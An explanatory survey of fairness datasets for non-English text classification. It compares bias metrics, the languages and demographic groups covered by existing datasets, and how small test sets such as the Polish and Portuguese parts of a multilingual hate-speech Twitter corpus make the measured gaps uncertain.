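# Fairness datasets for non-English text classification: the languages, tasks and demographic groups they cover

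## What a fairness dataset contains and how unfairness is scored

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text a label from a fixed set. A hate-speech filter, for example, labels posts as hateful or not hateful. Other classifiers predict a person's occupation from a biography, or a court's ruling from the facts of a case. A fairness dataset is a collection of texts used to check whether a classifier works equally well for different groups of people, such as women and men, or older and younger writers.

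Most fairness datasets are in English. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, attribute this to the dominance of English in language research and the resources available for it. Methods for finding or reducing bias in English may not work in other languages. Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias*, point out that Spanish has nouns that change with gender, and that Portuguese differs between Brazil and Portugal in word use and grammar.

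### Texts, labels and groups

A full fairness dataset has three parts: the texts, the correct label for each text, and a group for each text.

The texts may be real, such as tweets or judgments, or researchers may write them for the test. Zhang and colleagues explain that each choice has a drawback. Sentences built from a template (a sentence with slots for names or group terms) let researchers control exactly what varies, but have little of the variety of ordinary language. Real text has that variety, but it also carries the prejudices of its writers, so an evaluator may struggle to tell whether a skewed result comes from the classifier or from the texts.

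The correct labels usually come from human annotators, and every error rate is calculated from these labels. If annotators tend to mark one group's harmless slang as hateful, a classifier that makes the same mistake will look accurate. Huang and colleagues raise this concern about their own data, citing research in which annotators were more likely to label tweets with African American English words as hate speech.

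The groups divide people along a demographic dimension, meaning a trait such as gender, age, religion or caste. A text can involve several people, so the evaluator has to decide whose trait counts. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between the gender of the person a text is about, the person it addresses and the person who wrote it. In the paper's English data, the language associated with gender differs between these roles. A model trained to recognise the author's gender was right 78% of the time on that task, but only 47% of the time on the gender of the person discussed.

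An author attribute is a trait of the person who wrote the text. Huang and colleagues collected hate-speech tweets in Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, as well as English, with estimates of each author's age, gender, race and country. Researchers can use such data to check whether a filter deletes harmless posts by one group of users more often than those by another. Google's *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (2020) uses this harm as its example.

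A subject attribute is a trait of the person the text is about, such as the surgeon's gender in a French biography of a surgeon, regardless of who wrote it. If a classifier recognises male surgeons from their biographies more reliably than female ones, a recruiter who relies on it will overlook qualified women.

A text can also mention a group without being about any particular member of it. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) uses Spanish tweets labelled for comments aimed at women and at migrants. A filter can harm migrants by deleting harmless posts about them, including their own, just because the posts contain the word for migrants, or by missing insults against them and leaving the abuse online.

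One post can therefore belong to a different group under each reading. A Spanish man writing about a Moroccan neighbour may complain about migrants in general. A filter that treats male and female authors alike may still treat posts about women badly, and a dataset with only author attributes will not show this. Datasets with author attributes are scarcer than those with attributes of the people written about. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, reviewed 17 English benchmarks for text-generating models and found that the people at risk of harm were the subjects of the text in all but three.

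### Representational and allocational harm

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds of harm that fairness research distinguishes. Allocational harm arises when an automated system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. Representational harm arises when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist.

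Of the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, reviewed 106 papers on multilingual and non-English bias and found that the papers analyse only representational harm. They attribute this to a lack of labelled data in most languages, which therefore have few or no predictive systems that allocate anything. This is plausible for most of the world's languages, but less so for Spanish or Italian, where hate-speech classifiers exist and a wrongly deleted post harms its author.

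Researchers disagree about which type of harm a gap in a classifier's error rates is. Blodgett and colleagues classify it as representational harm. Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury (2023), in *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English*, suggest that it can be a form of allocational harm when a model performs worse in languages with fewer resources. Rauh and colleagues add a third category, "capability fairness", for unequal performance on any task, because benchmarks rarely track how a system affects who actually gets jobs and loans.

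The third category seems the safest, since an error rate alone does not show who is harmed. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a classifier that gives high toxicity scores to any comment containing the word "gay". If a website deletes high-scoring comments, people who use the word have their comments removed. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments with the word may appear earlier than others. If the site publishes all reviewed comments in one batch, the bias may harm no author.

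### Intrinsic and extrinsic metrics

Many classifiers are built on a pretrained model, a language model trained on large amounts of general text before being adapted to a task. An intrinsic metric measures bias in the pretrained model itself, either in its word representations (the lists of numbers that stand for words) or in its word probabilities. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues give the example of a model in which words for men are closer to words about careers and science, and words for women are closer to words about family. An extrinsic metric measures bias in a system's outputs on its actual task, for instance by comparing how often a hiring classifier rejects qualified women and qualified men.

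Intrinsic metrics are practical outside English because researchers can extend them across many languages, as *EuroGEST* (2025) notes. But they are a weak guide to a classifier's behaviour. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic metrics, and *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) gives the same warning.

### Equality difference

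The most common extrinsic scores start from two error rates. For a hate-speech filter, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless posts that the filter flags as hateful. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of hateful posts that it lets through. Dixon and colleagues compute each rate for the whole test set, then for each group, and add up the distances between the two:

$$\text{False positive equality difference} = \sum_{g \in G} |FPR - FPR_g|$$

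$$\text{False negative equality difference} = \sum_{g \in G} |FNR - FNR_g|$$

Here $G$ is the set of groups and $FPR_g$ is the false positive rate for group $g$. If every group has the same rate, the score is zero.

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 12% of women's harmless posts and 8% of men's, and the test set has equal numbers of harmless posts by women and men. The overall false positive rate is then 10%. Each group's rate differs from it by two percentage points, so the equality difference is |0.10 − 0.12| + |0.10 − 0.08| = 0.04.

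With two groups, the equality difference equals the gap between their rates, whatever the size of each group, because the overall rate always falls between the two. With more groups, the score is harder to interpret. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, compare this formula with others and show that it does not divide by the number of groups. For six nationalities of equal size, three with a rate of 12% and three with 8%, the score is 0.12. That is three times the score for the women and men above, although the largest gap between any two groups is still 4 percentage points. Equality differences from datasets with different numbers of groups are therefore not comparable.

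The score also doesn't show which group has the higher rate. If the filter had flagged 12% of men's harmless posts and 8% of women's, the result would still be 0.04, so an evaluator needs the separate rates as well. The score is unstable when groups are small. In a group with 25 harmless posts, one extra mistake moves the false positive rate by four percentage points, as much as the whole gap in the example. Huang and colleagues left race and country out of their fairness tests for Italian and Polish because the groups were so uneven.

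### Gaps in performance

A simpler score subtracts one group's performance from another's:

$$\text{Gap} = M_a - M_b$$

$M$ can be any measure of performance. Accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of hateful posts that it catches, and precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. Czarnowska and colleagues express 22 published fairness scores in a common notation and find that they differ mainly in what they measure and how they compare it.

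The choice of measure can decide the verdict. Imagine a test set with 100 posts by women and 100 by men, half of each hateful and half harmless, and a filter with these results:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Hateful posts missed | 0 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 0% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

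The accuracy gap is zero, but the equality difference is 0.20 for both false positives and false negatives. The classifier removes a fifth of women's harmless posts and leaves a fifth of men's hateful posts online. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues argue that the choice of measure should depend on the task. In hiring, the error to watch for is the rejection of a qualified woman. They report gaps in both precision and recall for hate-speech detection because both kinds of error do harm there.

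Both error rates also depend on a threshold. Most classifiers give each post a score between 0 and 1, and whoever runs them decides how high the score must be for the post to count as hateful. A popular measure that needs no threshold is the AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Dixon and colleagues show with a simulation that the AUC can also mislead. They took comments containing the words "tall", "average" and "short" and simulated a classifier that scores every comment with "short" too high. Within each word's set of comments, the AUC was still 0.93. On all the comments together, it fell to 0.79 because many harmless comments with "short" scored higher than toxic comments from the other sets.

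### Score changes within a counterfactual pair

A counterfactual pair is two texts that are identical except for the group they mention. Instead of comparing error rates across many different texts, the evaluator swaps the group and watches the classifier's score. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, use the absolute change:

$$\text{Pair gap} = |f(x) - f(x')|$$

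The original text is $x$, its altered twin is $x'$, and $f$ is the classifier's score. The gap between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ is averaged over a text's twins if it has several, and then over all texts. In one example, a toxicity classifier scored "Some people are gay" at 98% and "Some people are straight" at 2%, a gap of 0.96.

Garg and colleagues point out that a classifier can do well on error rates by group and badly on pairs, or the reverse. If two group names occur only in different kinds of sentence, the classifier may label all of those sentences correctly and still change its answer when someone swaps the names. Equal scores within each pair can also both be wrong, so a fairness score means little without the classifier's overall performance. For example, a filter that calls every text harmless has a pair gap of zero. Its equality differences are also zero, because it wrongly flags nobody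 and misses all hateful posts from every group.

Some sentence pairs should not receive equal scores. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult online, but "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric. They expect fewer of them among harmless comments, so they score harmless and toxic comments separately. Which pairs are asymmetric depends on the task and on local sensibilities, so someone who knows how speakers use the words has to decide for each language.

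### Six classes of language

The data available in a language limit how much of this an evaluator can do. A low-resource language has little labelled text for training or testing, however many people speak it. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) compares two unnamed official languages with about 29 million and 18 million native speakers. The one with more speakers has 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 entries in two big catalogues of language datasets, while the other has 5,500 articles and two entries.

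Joshi and colleagues used those same two counts, catalogue entries for labelled data and Wikipedia pages for unlabelled text, to sort nearly 2,500 languages into six classes:

| Class | Data available | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Greenlandic | 222 | 1.0 billion |
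| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Much unlabelled text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Much unlabelled text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Much of both | English, Spanish, German | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The classes are a rough measure from 2020. A dataset counts as one unit whatever its size, and data outside the two catalogues do not count. A high class does not guarantee fairness data, since a language can have hundreds of labelled datasets but none that record the age or religion of the people concerned.

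In a low-class language, a low bias score may not mean that a model is fair. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026), a test of stereotyping in large language models, includes a small trial in African languages. Bias scores on items translated from English stayed within 0.08 of the English scores. But on items generated directly in Swahili, a class 2 language, and in Yoruba, scores dropped to about zero, probably because the models understood too little of the text to show a preference.

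## Surveys of which languages, tasks and groups are covered

Surveys published since 2023 list from seven to 124 datasets. The totals differ so much mainly because the surveys count different things, and most of the 124 cannot be used to test a classifier.

### The list of 2023

Ramesh and colleagues reviewed research on fairness in languages other than English and listed seven datasets. They did not describe a systematic search. For each dataset, they gave the languages, the task, the demographic dimensions and whether the metric is intrinsic or extrinsic.

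They class five of the seven as text classification. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) predicts people's occupations from biographies in English, Spanish, German and French. The list also includes the hate-speech tweets of Huang and colleagues and a 2022 paper by the same first author, Xiaolei Huang, *Easy Adaptation to Mitigate Gender Bias in Multilingual Text Classification*. *FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) brings together four collections of court cases in five languages. *Mapping the Multilingual Margins* (Câmara, Taneja and colleagues, 2022) uses short English, Spanish and Arabic sentences that differ only in the person they mention.

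The other two entries are for masked language modelling, in which a pretrained model fills in a hidden word. Kaneko and colleagues (2022) cover eight languages besides English, and Liang and colleagues (2020) cover Chinese. Both use intrinsic metrics of gender bias, so neither tests a classifier.

One of the five entries listed as classification is also actually regression, which predicts a number rather than a label from a fixed set. Câmara and colleagues trained systems to predict how strongly a tweet expresses anger, fear, joy or sadness, on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator can compare the predicted anger for two names, but must choose a cut-off before calculating a false positive rate. The test sentences would still work with a classifier that labels emotions, which is a reason to keep them in a comparison.

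The list by Ramesh and colleagues also has gaps. In 2020, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested hate-speech classifiers on Spanish tweets about women and migrants. Ramesh and colleagues cite that paper for its warning about intrinsic metrics but don't list its data.

Ramesh and colleagues doubt that a longer list of datasets would solve the problem, because the world has too many languages and cultures to cover them all. They argue that researchers need ways of measuring bias that do not depend on a new dataset for each one. This is a good reason not to expect complete coverage, but a weaker reason not to build more datasets, because an evaluator cannot calculate a group's error rate without labelled texts. Ramesh and colleagues themselves point out that Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, each with tens or hundreds of millions of native speakers, had little or no fairness data.

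### 124 benchmarks, few of them for classifiers

Gamboa and colleagues searched more systematically, using the ACL Anthology (a large archive of papers on language technology), a database of engineering papers and the proceedings of three conferences. They looked for titles or abstracts that combined a word such as "bias" or "fair" with "multilingual" or the name of a language. After removing papers about other kinds of bias, such as statistical bias, they had 106 papers from before 2025, 97 of them from the ACL Anthology.

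These papers use 124 bias benchmarks, or test sets for bias. Many benchmarks cover several languages, so Gamboa and colleagues split them into 376 single-language parts. The parts cover 67 languages other than English, but very unevenly:

| Language | Single-language parts |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 30 |
| Spanish | 28 |
| French | 24 |
| German | 24 |
| Arabic | 20 |
| Hindi | 16 |
| Indonesian | 9 |
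| Swahili | 2 |
| Hausa, Javanese | 0 |

The five languages with the most parts account for a third of the total, while 21 languages have only one part each. About 64% of the parts are in Indo-European languages, and 70% are in languages from the two best-resourced of the six classes described above. Five of the world's 35 most widely spoken languages, including Hausa and Javanese, have no parts.

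The benchmarks cover groups as unevenly as they cover languages. They measure bias along 24 dimensions, including caste and household registration in China, but 92 of the 106 papers study sexism.

By these figures, Hindi and Arabic no longer look neglected. But most of the benchmarks test pretrained models, not classifiers, as the survey's breakdown by format shows:

| Format | Benchmarks | Share |
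|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual sentences | 42 | 34.1% |
| Prompts for a model to answer or continue | 37 | 30.1% |
| Word lists | 36 | 29.3% |
| Texts to classify | 8 | 6.5% |

The figures add up to 123, one fewer than the total number of benchmarks. About one benchmark in 15 therefore tests a classification task.

That share is a rough estimate. One of the two papers that Gamboa and colleagues give as examples of this format uses artificial French, so not all eight benchmarks contain ordinary text. However, an evaluator could run some of the counterfactual sentences, such as those of Câmara and colleagues, through a classifier. Most of the 42 sets instead test which of two sentences a pretrained model assigns a higher probability.

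Some of the 376 parts may also be duplicates. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), a count of multilingual tests of every kind, found that 22 of 51 benchmarks included datasets from other sources, so it counts each dataset once per language. Gamboa and colleagues do not mention correcting for duplicates, although their scheme for describing benchmarks has a category for reused ones.

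Gamboa and colleagues cite only three of the seven datasets on the 2023 list: those of Xiaolei Huang, Kaneko and Câmara. They do not cite FairLex or the Twitter corpus, although both titles match the survey's search terms. Both may still be among the 106 papers they reviewed, since the survey does not cite all of them.

### Why a search for fairness datasets misses classification data

Zhang and colleagues set out to survey fairness datasets in any language. They searched four academic databases for "fairness datasets" and "fairness benchmarks", found 137 candidates and kept 16, although they report in the abstract that they analysed 24 benchmarks. Datasets had to be fully documented and have fairness as their main purpose.

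Zhang and colleagues' results contain very little that helps in evaluating non-English classifiers. One table compares nine datasets of counterfactual sentences, six of them in English only. Its one entry for sentiment and classification is the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of English template sentences from 2018. The table lists the corpus as English, although Câmara and colleagues had published Spanish and Arabic versions three years before the table appeared.

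The survey's categories explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues divide fairness datasets into counterfactual sentences and prompts. Neither category fits a collection of real tweets or judgments with a group label for each text, which is the kind of data needed to calculate error rates by group.

Fairness datasets tend to start as collections made for other purposes. Huang and colleagues requested 16 published hate-speech datasets, obtained seven and added estimates of each writer's traits. Chalkidis and colleagues used existing collections of court cases, including Chinese cases that other researchers had labelled with the defendant's gender. A search for fairness datasets will not find such texts until someone adds the group labels, so more raw material probably exists than the surveys list.

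### The datasets compared

The table below covers the seven entries from 2023, the Spanish tweets that the list leaves out, and two later datasets. One is a set of English sentiment templates that researchers adapted to Italian, Chinese, Hebrew and Spanish in 2023. The other is *The Lou Dataset* (2024), which tests how gender-fair language (wording that does not treat the masculine form as the default) affects German text classifiers. FairLex has two rows because its Chinese and Swiss cases have different labels. A dash marks a detail that Ramesh and colleagues do not record.

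| Dataset | Languages besides English | Task | Metric | Dimensions | Whose trait | Source of the trait label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2020 | French, German, Spanish | Occupation from a biography | Intrinsic and extrinsic | Gender | Person described | Wording of the biography |
| Huang and colleagues, 2020 | Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Spanish | Hate speech | Extrinsic | Age, gender, race, country | Author | Software estimates from the profile photo; profile location for country |
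| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, 2020 | Spanish | Hate speech | Intrinsic and extrinsic | Gender, migrant status | Group the tweet targets | Labels for the target |
| Xiaolei Huang, 2022 | Italian, Portuguese, Spanish | Text classification | Extrinsic | Gender | — | — |
| Câmara and colleagues, 2022 | Arabic, Spanish | Emotion intensity (regression, **not classification**) | Extrinsic | Gender, ethnicity, both combined | Person mentioned | Names and gendered phrases in templates |
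| Chalkidis and colleagues, 2022: Chinese cases | Chinese | Severity of a crime, measured by prison term | Extrinsic | Gender, region | Defendant (gender); court (region) | Annotations added to court records |
| Chalkidis and colleagues, 2022: Swiss cases | French, German, Italian | Whether the court approves a request | Extrinsic | Language, region, legal area | No person's: all three describe the case | Court records |
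| Sentiment templates, 2023 | Chinese, Hebrew, Italian, Spanish | Sentiment | Extrinsic | Gender, nationality, race, religion | Person or group mentioned | Group terms in templates |
| *The Lou Dataset*, 2024 | German | Text classification | Extrinsic | Gender | People mentioned | Gender-fair wording |
| Kaneko and colleagues, 2022 | Arabic, Chinese, German, Indonesian, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish | Masked language modelling (**not classification**) | Intrinsic | Gender | — | — |
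| Liang and colleagues, 2020 | Chinese | Masked language modelling (**not classification**) | Intrinsic | Gender | — | — |

The column showing whose trait is covered matters as much as the column listing the demographic dimensions. Gender appears in almost every row, but the Polish tweets cover the author's gender and the German biographies cover the subject's, so neither dataset can replace the other.

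### Which combinations an evaluator can test

A survey may list several languages and demographic dimensions for a dataset that does not cover every combination of them. FairLex is the clearest example. Ramesh and colleagues list it under German, French, Italian and Chinese, with gender and age among its dimensions. But only the European Court of Human Rights cases have age labels, and those cases are in English. The Swiss cases, which are in German, French and Italian, have no labels for personal traits. Of the eight combinations of these languages and dimensions, FairLex therefore covers only gender in Chinese.

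A more reliable measure is the language-dimension cell: one language combined with one demographic dimension, counted only if a dataset can test it. For the five entries that Ramesh and colleagues class as text classification, multiplying each entry's languages by its dimensions gives 20 different cells for gender, age, and race or ethnicity. Checking the labels in each dataset reduces the number to 15. The table shows how many of the five entries can test each cell:

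| Language | Gender | Age | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Portuguese | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Italian | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Polish | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Arabic | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chinese | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| German | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Languages covered** | **8** | **4** | **3** |

Three of the five lost cells are for age in German, French and Chinese, and they were lost because FairLex has age labels only for English. The other two are for race in Italian and Polish, which Huang and colleagues labelled but did not test. Only 1.8% of the Italian users and about nine of the 86 Polish users are labelled as non-white.

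None of the five entries covers religion, disability, sexual orientation or caste in any language. If those four dimensions are included, a table of the eight languages by seven dimensions has 56 cells, of which 41 are empty. Some of the empty cells are not serious gaps, since few evaluators will need to test for caste in Polish, but religion and disability matter in all eight languages. Caste would matter in Hindi, which is not one of the eight. All eight languages belong to the two best-resourced classes.

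The count of 15 cells is generous, partly because it includes the regression data of Câmara and colleagues. Excluding those data removes both Arabic cells and leaves 13 cells in seven languages.

Eleven of the 15 cells also depend on a single entry each, so nobody can check their results against a second dataset. The real number may be higher, because Xiaolei Huang's 2022 paper covers the same languages as the Twitter corpus except Polish and may use the same tweets. If it does, gender in Italian and Portuguese would also depend on one dataset.

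A covered cell may still provide only a weak test. The Polish tweets come from 86 popular accounts, about 28 of which belong to women by the software's estimate. All four age cells come from the same corpus, and Huang and colleagues split its users at the median age. In the Spanish data the median is 27, so someone aged 28 counts as older, and a filter that works poorly for pensioners could still pass the test.

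The five entries for age cover only the ages of authors, so they cannot be used to test whether a non-English classifier makes more mistakes on texts about older people.

Country and region could add a few more cells, depending on how a demographic group is defined. Researchers can use the Twitter corpus to test whether a filter treats users in Spain differently from other writers of Spanish, and can run a similar test for Brazil. In the Chinese and Swiss datasets, region describes where the court is or where the case began. It may correlate with people's origins or income, but it isn't a personal trait.

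### What later datasets add

The sentiment templates from 2023 fill the most cells. If an evaluator can test every dimension of the templates in every language, they add eight cells: religion in Italian, Chinese, Hebrew and Spanish; race in Italian, Chinese and Hebrew; and gender in Hebrew. This would bring the total to 23 cells in nine languages. Hebrew, from the third class, would be the first language outside the two best-resourced classes. The templates also cover nationality.

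The sentences are artificial, so a classifier with equal scores for Muslims and Christians could still make more mistakes on real reviews or posts about one of the two groups.

The German biographies already cover gender, but the Lou Dataset adds a test of whether a classifier's prediction changes when a writer uses gender-fair wording. The Spanish tweets about women and migrants add migrant status, which none of the surveys' classification entries include.

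No row of the comparison has an entry for disability, sexual orientation or caste. Researchers have collected stereotypes about all three. For example, Gamboa and colleagues cite benchmarks on caste in India and on prejudice against LGBTQIA+ people in Norwegian. But lists of stereotypes do not include the correct labels needed to count a classifier's mistakes.

Newer tests of text generation cover more languages. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) contains 8,400 prompts for models to write debates involving groups such as Arabs, Indians and Africans, in seven languages including Swahili and Nigerian Pidgin. A hostile portrayal of Africans in Swahili is evidence of bias in the model that wrote it, but it doesn't measure how often a Swahili hate-speech filter would delete harmless posts.

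Data are scarce even for tests of pretrained models. In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) searched three language models for the internal units that contribute most to stereotyped answers. They needed two kinds of test in each language: pairs of more and less stereotyped sentences, and questions that invite a stereotyped answer. They found culturally suitable versions of both, not made by machine translation, in only four languages: English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They attribute this limit to the shortage of non-English bias datasets. The Filipino sentence pairs covered only two of the study's seven dimensions, gender and sexual orientation.

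### Tasks covered and missing

For the datasets with labels for a personal trait or a group, the named tasks are few:

| Task | Languages besides English |
|---|---|
| Hate speech | Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Spanish |
| Sentiment | Chinese, Hebrew, Italian, Spanish |
| Occupation from a biography | French, German, Spanish |
| Severity of a crime | Chinese |
| Emotion intensity (regression) | Arabic, Spanish |

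No task covers more than four languages, which makes comparisons between languages difficult. If an evaluator found a larger gender gap in German than in Polish, the German result would come from biographies and the Polish one from hate speech. The cause could then be the task, the texts, or whether gender refers to the writer or the person described, rather than the language. Spanish offers the most options, since an evaluator can measure gender gaps with tweets, biographies and template sentences, and check whether a model that does well on one does well on the others.

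The datasets leave out most decisions with large consequences for individuals. Zhang and colleagues name hiring, loan approval, sentencing and medical diagnosis as areas where people now use language models. The biographies are a stand-in for hiring, although a short biography is not a job application and a person's occupation is not a measure of their suitability for a job. The Chinese cases are closer to a real decision because the label reflects the prison term a court imposed. No dataset in the comparison covers loans or medical texts.

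Ramesh and colleagues also found no work on bias in code-switching, where people move between two languages within a conversation or sentence. A filter that works equally well for two groups in pure Hindi and pure English might still fail the group that mixes the languages more often.

Many languages have few test datasets of any kind, let alone for fairness. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* counts 242 datasets for testing any ability, in 219 languages, and sorts them into 15 kinds of task. The ten best-resourced languages have tests for a median of 14 kinds, but the 160 low-resource ones typically have tests for only one to three, all within a single benchmark. Questions about facts and general knowledge dominate in every region. In most of these languages, anyone testing a hate-speech filter for fairness would first have to collect posts and label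 them as hateful or harmless.

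## Posts labelled with the author's demographics

Researchers can test whether a hate-speech filter treats its users equally by running it on real posts labelled with the author's gender, age or other traits. Annotators have already marked each post as hateful or harmless, so researchers can compare the filter's false positive and false negative rates across groups.

A gap between groups may have an indirect cause. If younger users post more about football and the filter handles football insults badly, they will lose more of their harmless posts, and the data will show an age gap even though the filter has no information about age.

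Authors' demographics are hard to find because collections of hateful posts rarely include them. When these datasets do report demographics, they are often the annotators'. For example, *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counts 33 that report their annotators' ages. Researchers can use such data to study how annotators of different ages judge a post, but not to test whether a filter treats older authors fairly.

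### The Multilingual Twitter Corpus

The main non-English dataset of this type is the Twitter corpus of Huang and colleagues. They merged seven collections of tweets, reduced the various labels to hateful or not hateful, and used the authors' public profiles to estimate their traits. The English part has 83,077 tweets by 64,067 users. The other four are much smaller:

| Language | Tweets | Users | Hateful tweets | Women | Non-white users | Median age | Users in the main country |
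|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 5,671 | 3,810 | 19.5% | 31% | 1.8% | 43 | 78% (Italy) |
| Polish | 10,919 | 86 | 8.9% | 32% | 10.5% | 38 | 80% (Poland) |
| Portuguese | 1,852 | 600 | 20.5% | 57% | 49.2% | 26 | 44% (Brazil) |
| Spanish | 4,831 | 4,600 | 39.7% | 46% | 45.1% | 27 | 34% (Spain) |

Huang and colleagues used Face++, a commercial service, to estimate each user's age, race and gender from their profile picture. They identified the country by looking up the profile's location in Google Maps. For their fairness tests, they divided each trait into two groups: women and men, white and non-white, up to the median age and above it, and inside and outside the main country.

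They then trained four types of classifier in each language, using 70% of the tweets for training, 15% for choosing settings and 15% for the final test. They considered a recurrent neural network, which reads a text word by word, the best and most stable of the four. Its equality differences were:

| Language | Age, false negatives | Age, false positives | Gender, false negatives | Gender, false positives |
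|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Italian | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Polish | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Portuguese | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Spanish | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

As each trait has only two groups, each score is the difference between the two groups' error rates. The Polish classifier, for example, missed hateful tweets by one gender 34 percentage points more often than those by the other. Huang and colleagues conclude that age and gender matter most in Polish and Italian, and country in Spanish and Portuguese. In Spanish, both error rates of a simpler classifier based on word counts differed by 15 percentage points between users in Spain and users elsewhere.

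BERT, a pretrained model from Google, had some of the smallest gaps, mainly because it classified tweets poorly. In Polish, its AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and its gender gap in missed tweets was only 4 points.

### How many hateful tweets each gap depends on

Huang and colleagues did not test race or country in Italian and Polish, and the Italian figures for race show why. A test set with 15% of the 5,671 Italian tweets has about 851. If non-white users tweet as often as others, they wrote about 15 of these. If their tweets are hateful as often as the rest, about three are hateful. The miss rate for non-white users could then only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

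The actual number is even lower, because many tweets lack a usable label. *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (Shao, Ziser and colleagues, 2025), a paper on removing demographic information from language models, reports only five tweets by non-white users in the Italian test set. If the same proportion were hateful, that would be one tweet.

The gender groups are larger, but still small for measuring a miss rate, which depends only on the hateful tweets. If the true miss rate is $p$ for both groups, and the test set has $n_1$ and $n_2$ hateful tweets by the two genders, chance alone will keep the measured gap within this margin 95% of the time:

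$$\text{Margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_1} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n_2}}$$

A test set with 15% of the Portuguese data has about 278 tweets, of which about 57 are hateful. If women wrote 57% of those, matching their share of users, about 32 hateful tweets are by women and 25 by men. If the classifier misses 30% of each group's hateful tweets, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two miss rates is 24 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger, because this calculation assumes that the tweets are independent and the gender labels are correct.

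*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a toolkit for making classifiers fairer, gives actual counts of hateful tweets in the test sets. Some of its counts for other traits are impossible because they show more hateful tweets than total tweets, but the gender counts fit the size of each test set. The table shows the margin calculated from the gender counts at a miss rate of 30%, alongside the gender gaps that three papers report for the same corpus, all in percentage points.

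| Language | Hateful test tweets by each gender | Margin | Gap in Huang and colleagues | Gap in Delaney and colleagues | Gap in Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,096 and 1,447 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Italian | 63 and 19 | 24 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Polish | 172 and 13 | 26 | 34 | 21 | 12 |
| Portuguese | 24 and 55 | 22 | 10 | 17 | 12 |
| Spanish | 102 and 71 | 14 | 3 | 9 | 4 |

The three papers use different classifiers, and Shao and colleagues define the gap slightly differently, so the numbers need not match. But only one of the 12 non-English gaps, the 34-point gap for Polish, is larger than the margin. That gap depends on about 13 hateful tweets by one gender, so a single tweet changes that gender's miss rate by nearly 8 points. A different miss rate would not change these results much, since the margins would be about a third narrower at 10% and slightly wider at 50%.

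Small test sets also make filters look less fair than they are. The gap is an absolute difference, so random errors in opposite directions do not cancel out. At a miss rate of 30%, a perfectly fair filter would show an average gap of about 9 points on the Portuguese tweets, but only 1.5 points on the English ones. Much of the difference between languages could therefore reflect the number of hateful tweets, although Delaney and colleagues interpret the larger Polish and Portuguese gaps as a sign of more severe bias. They also warn that the shortage of hateful tweets makes their scores unstable.

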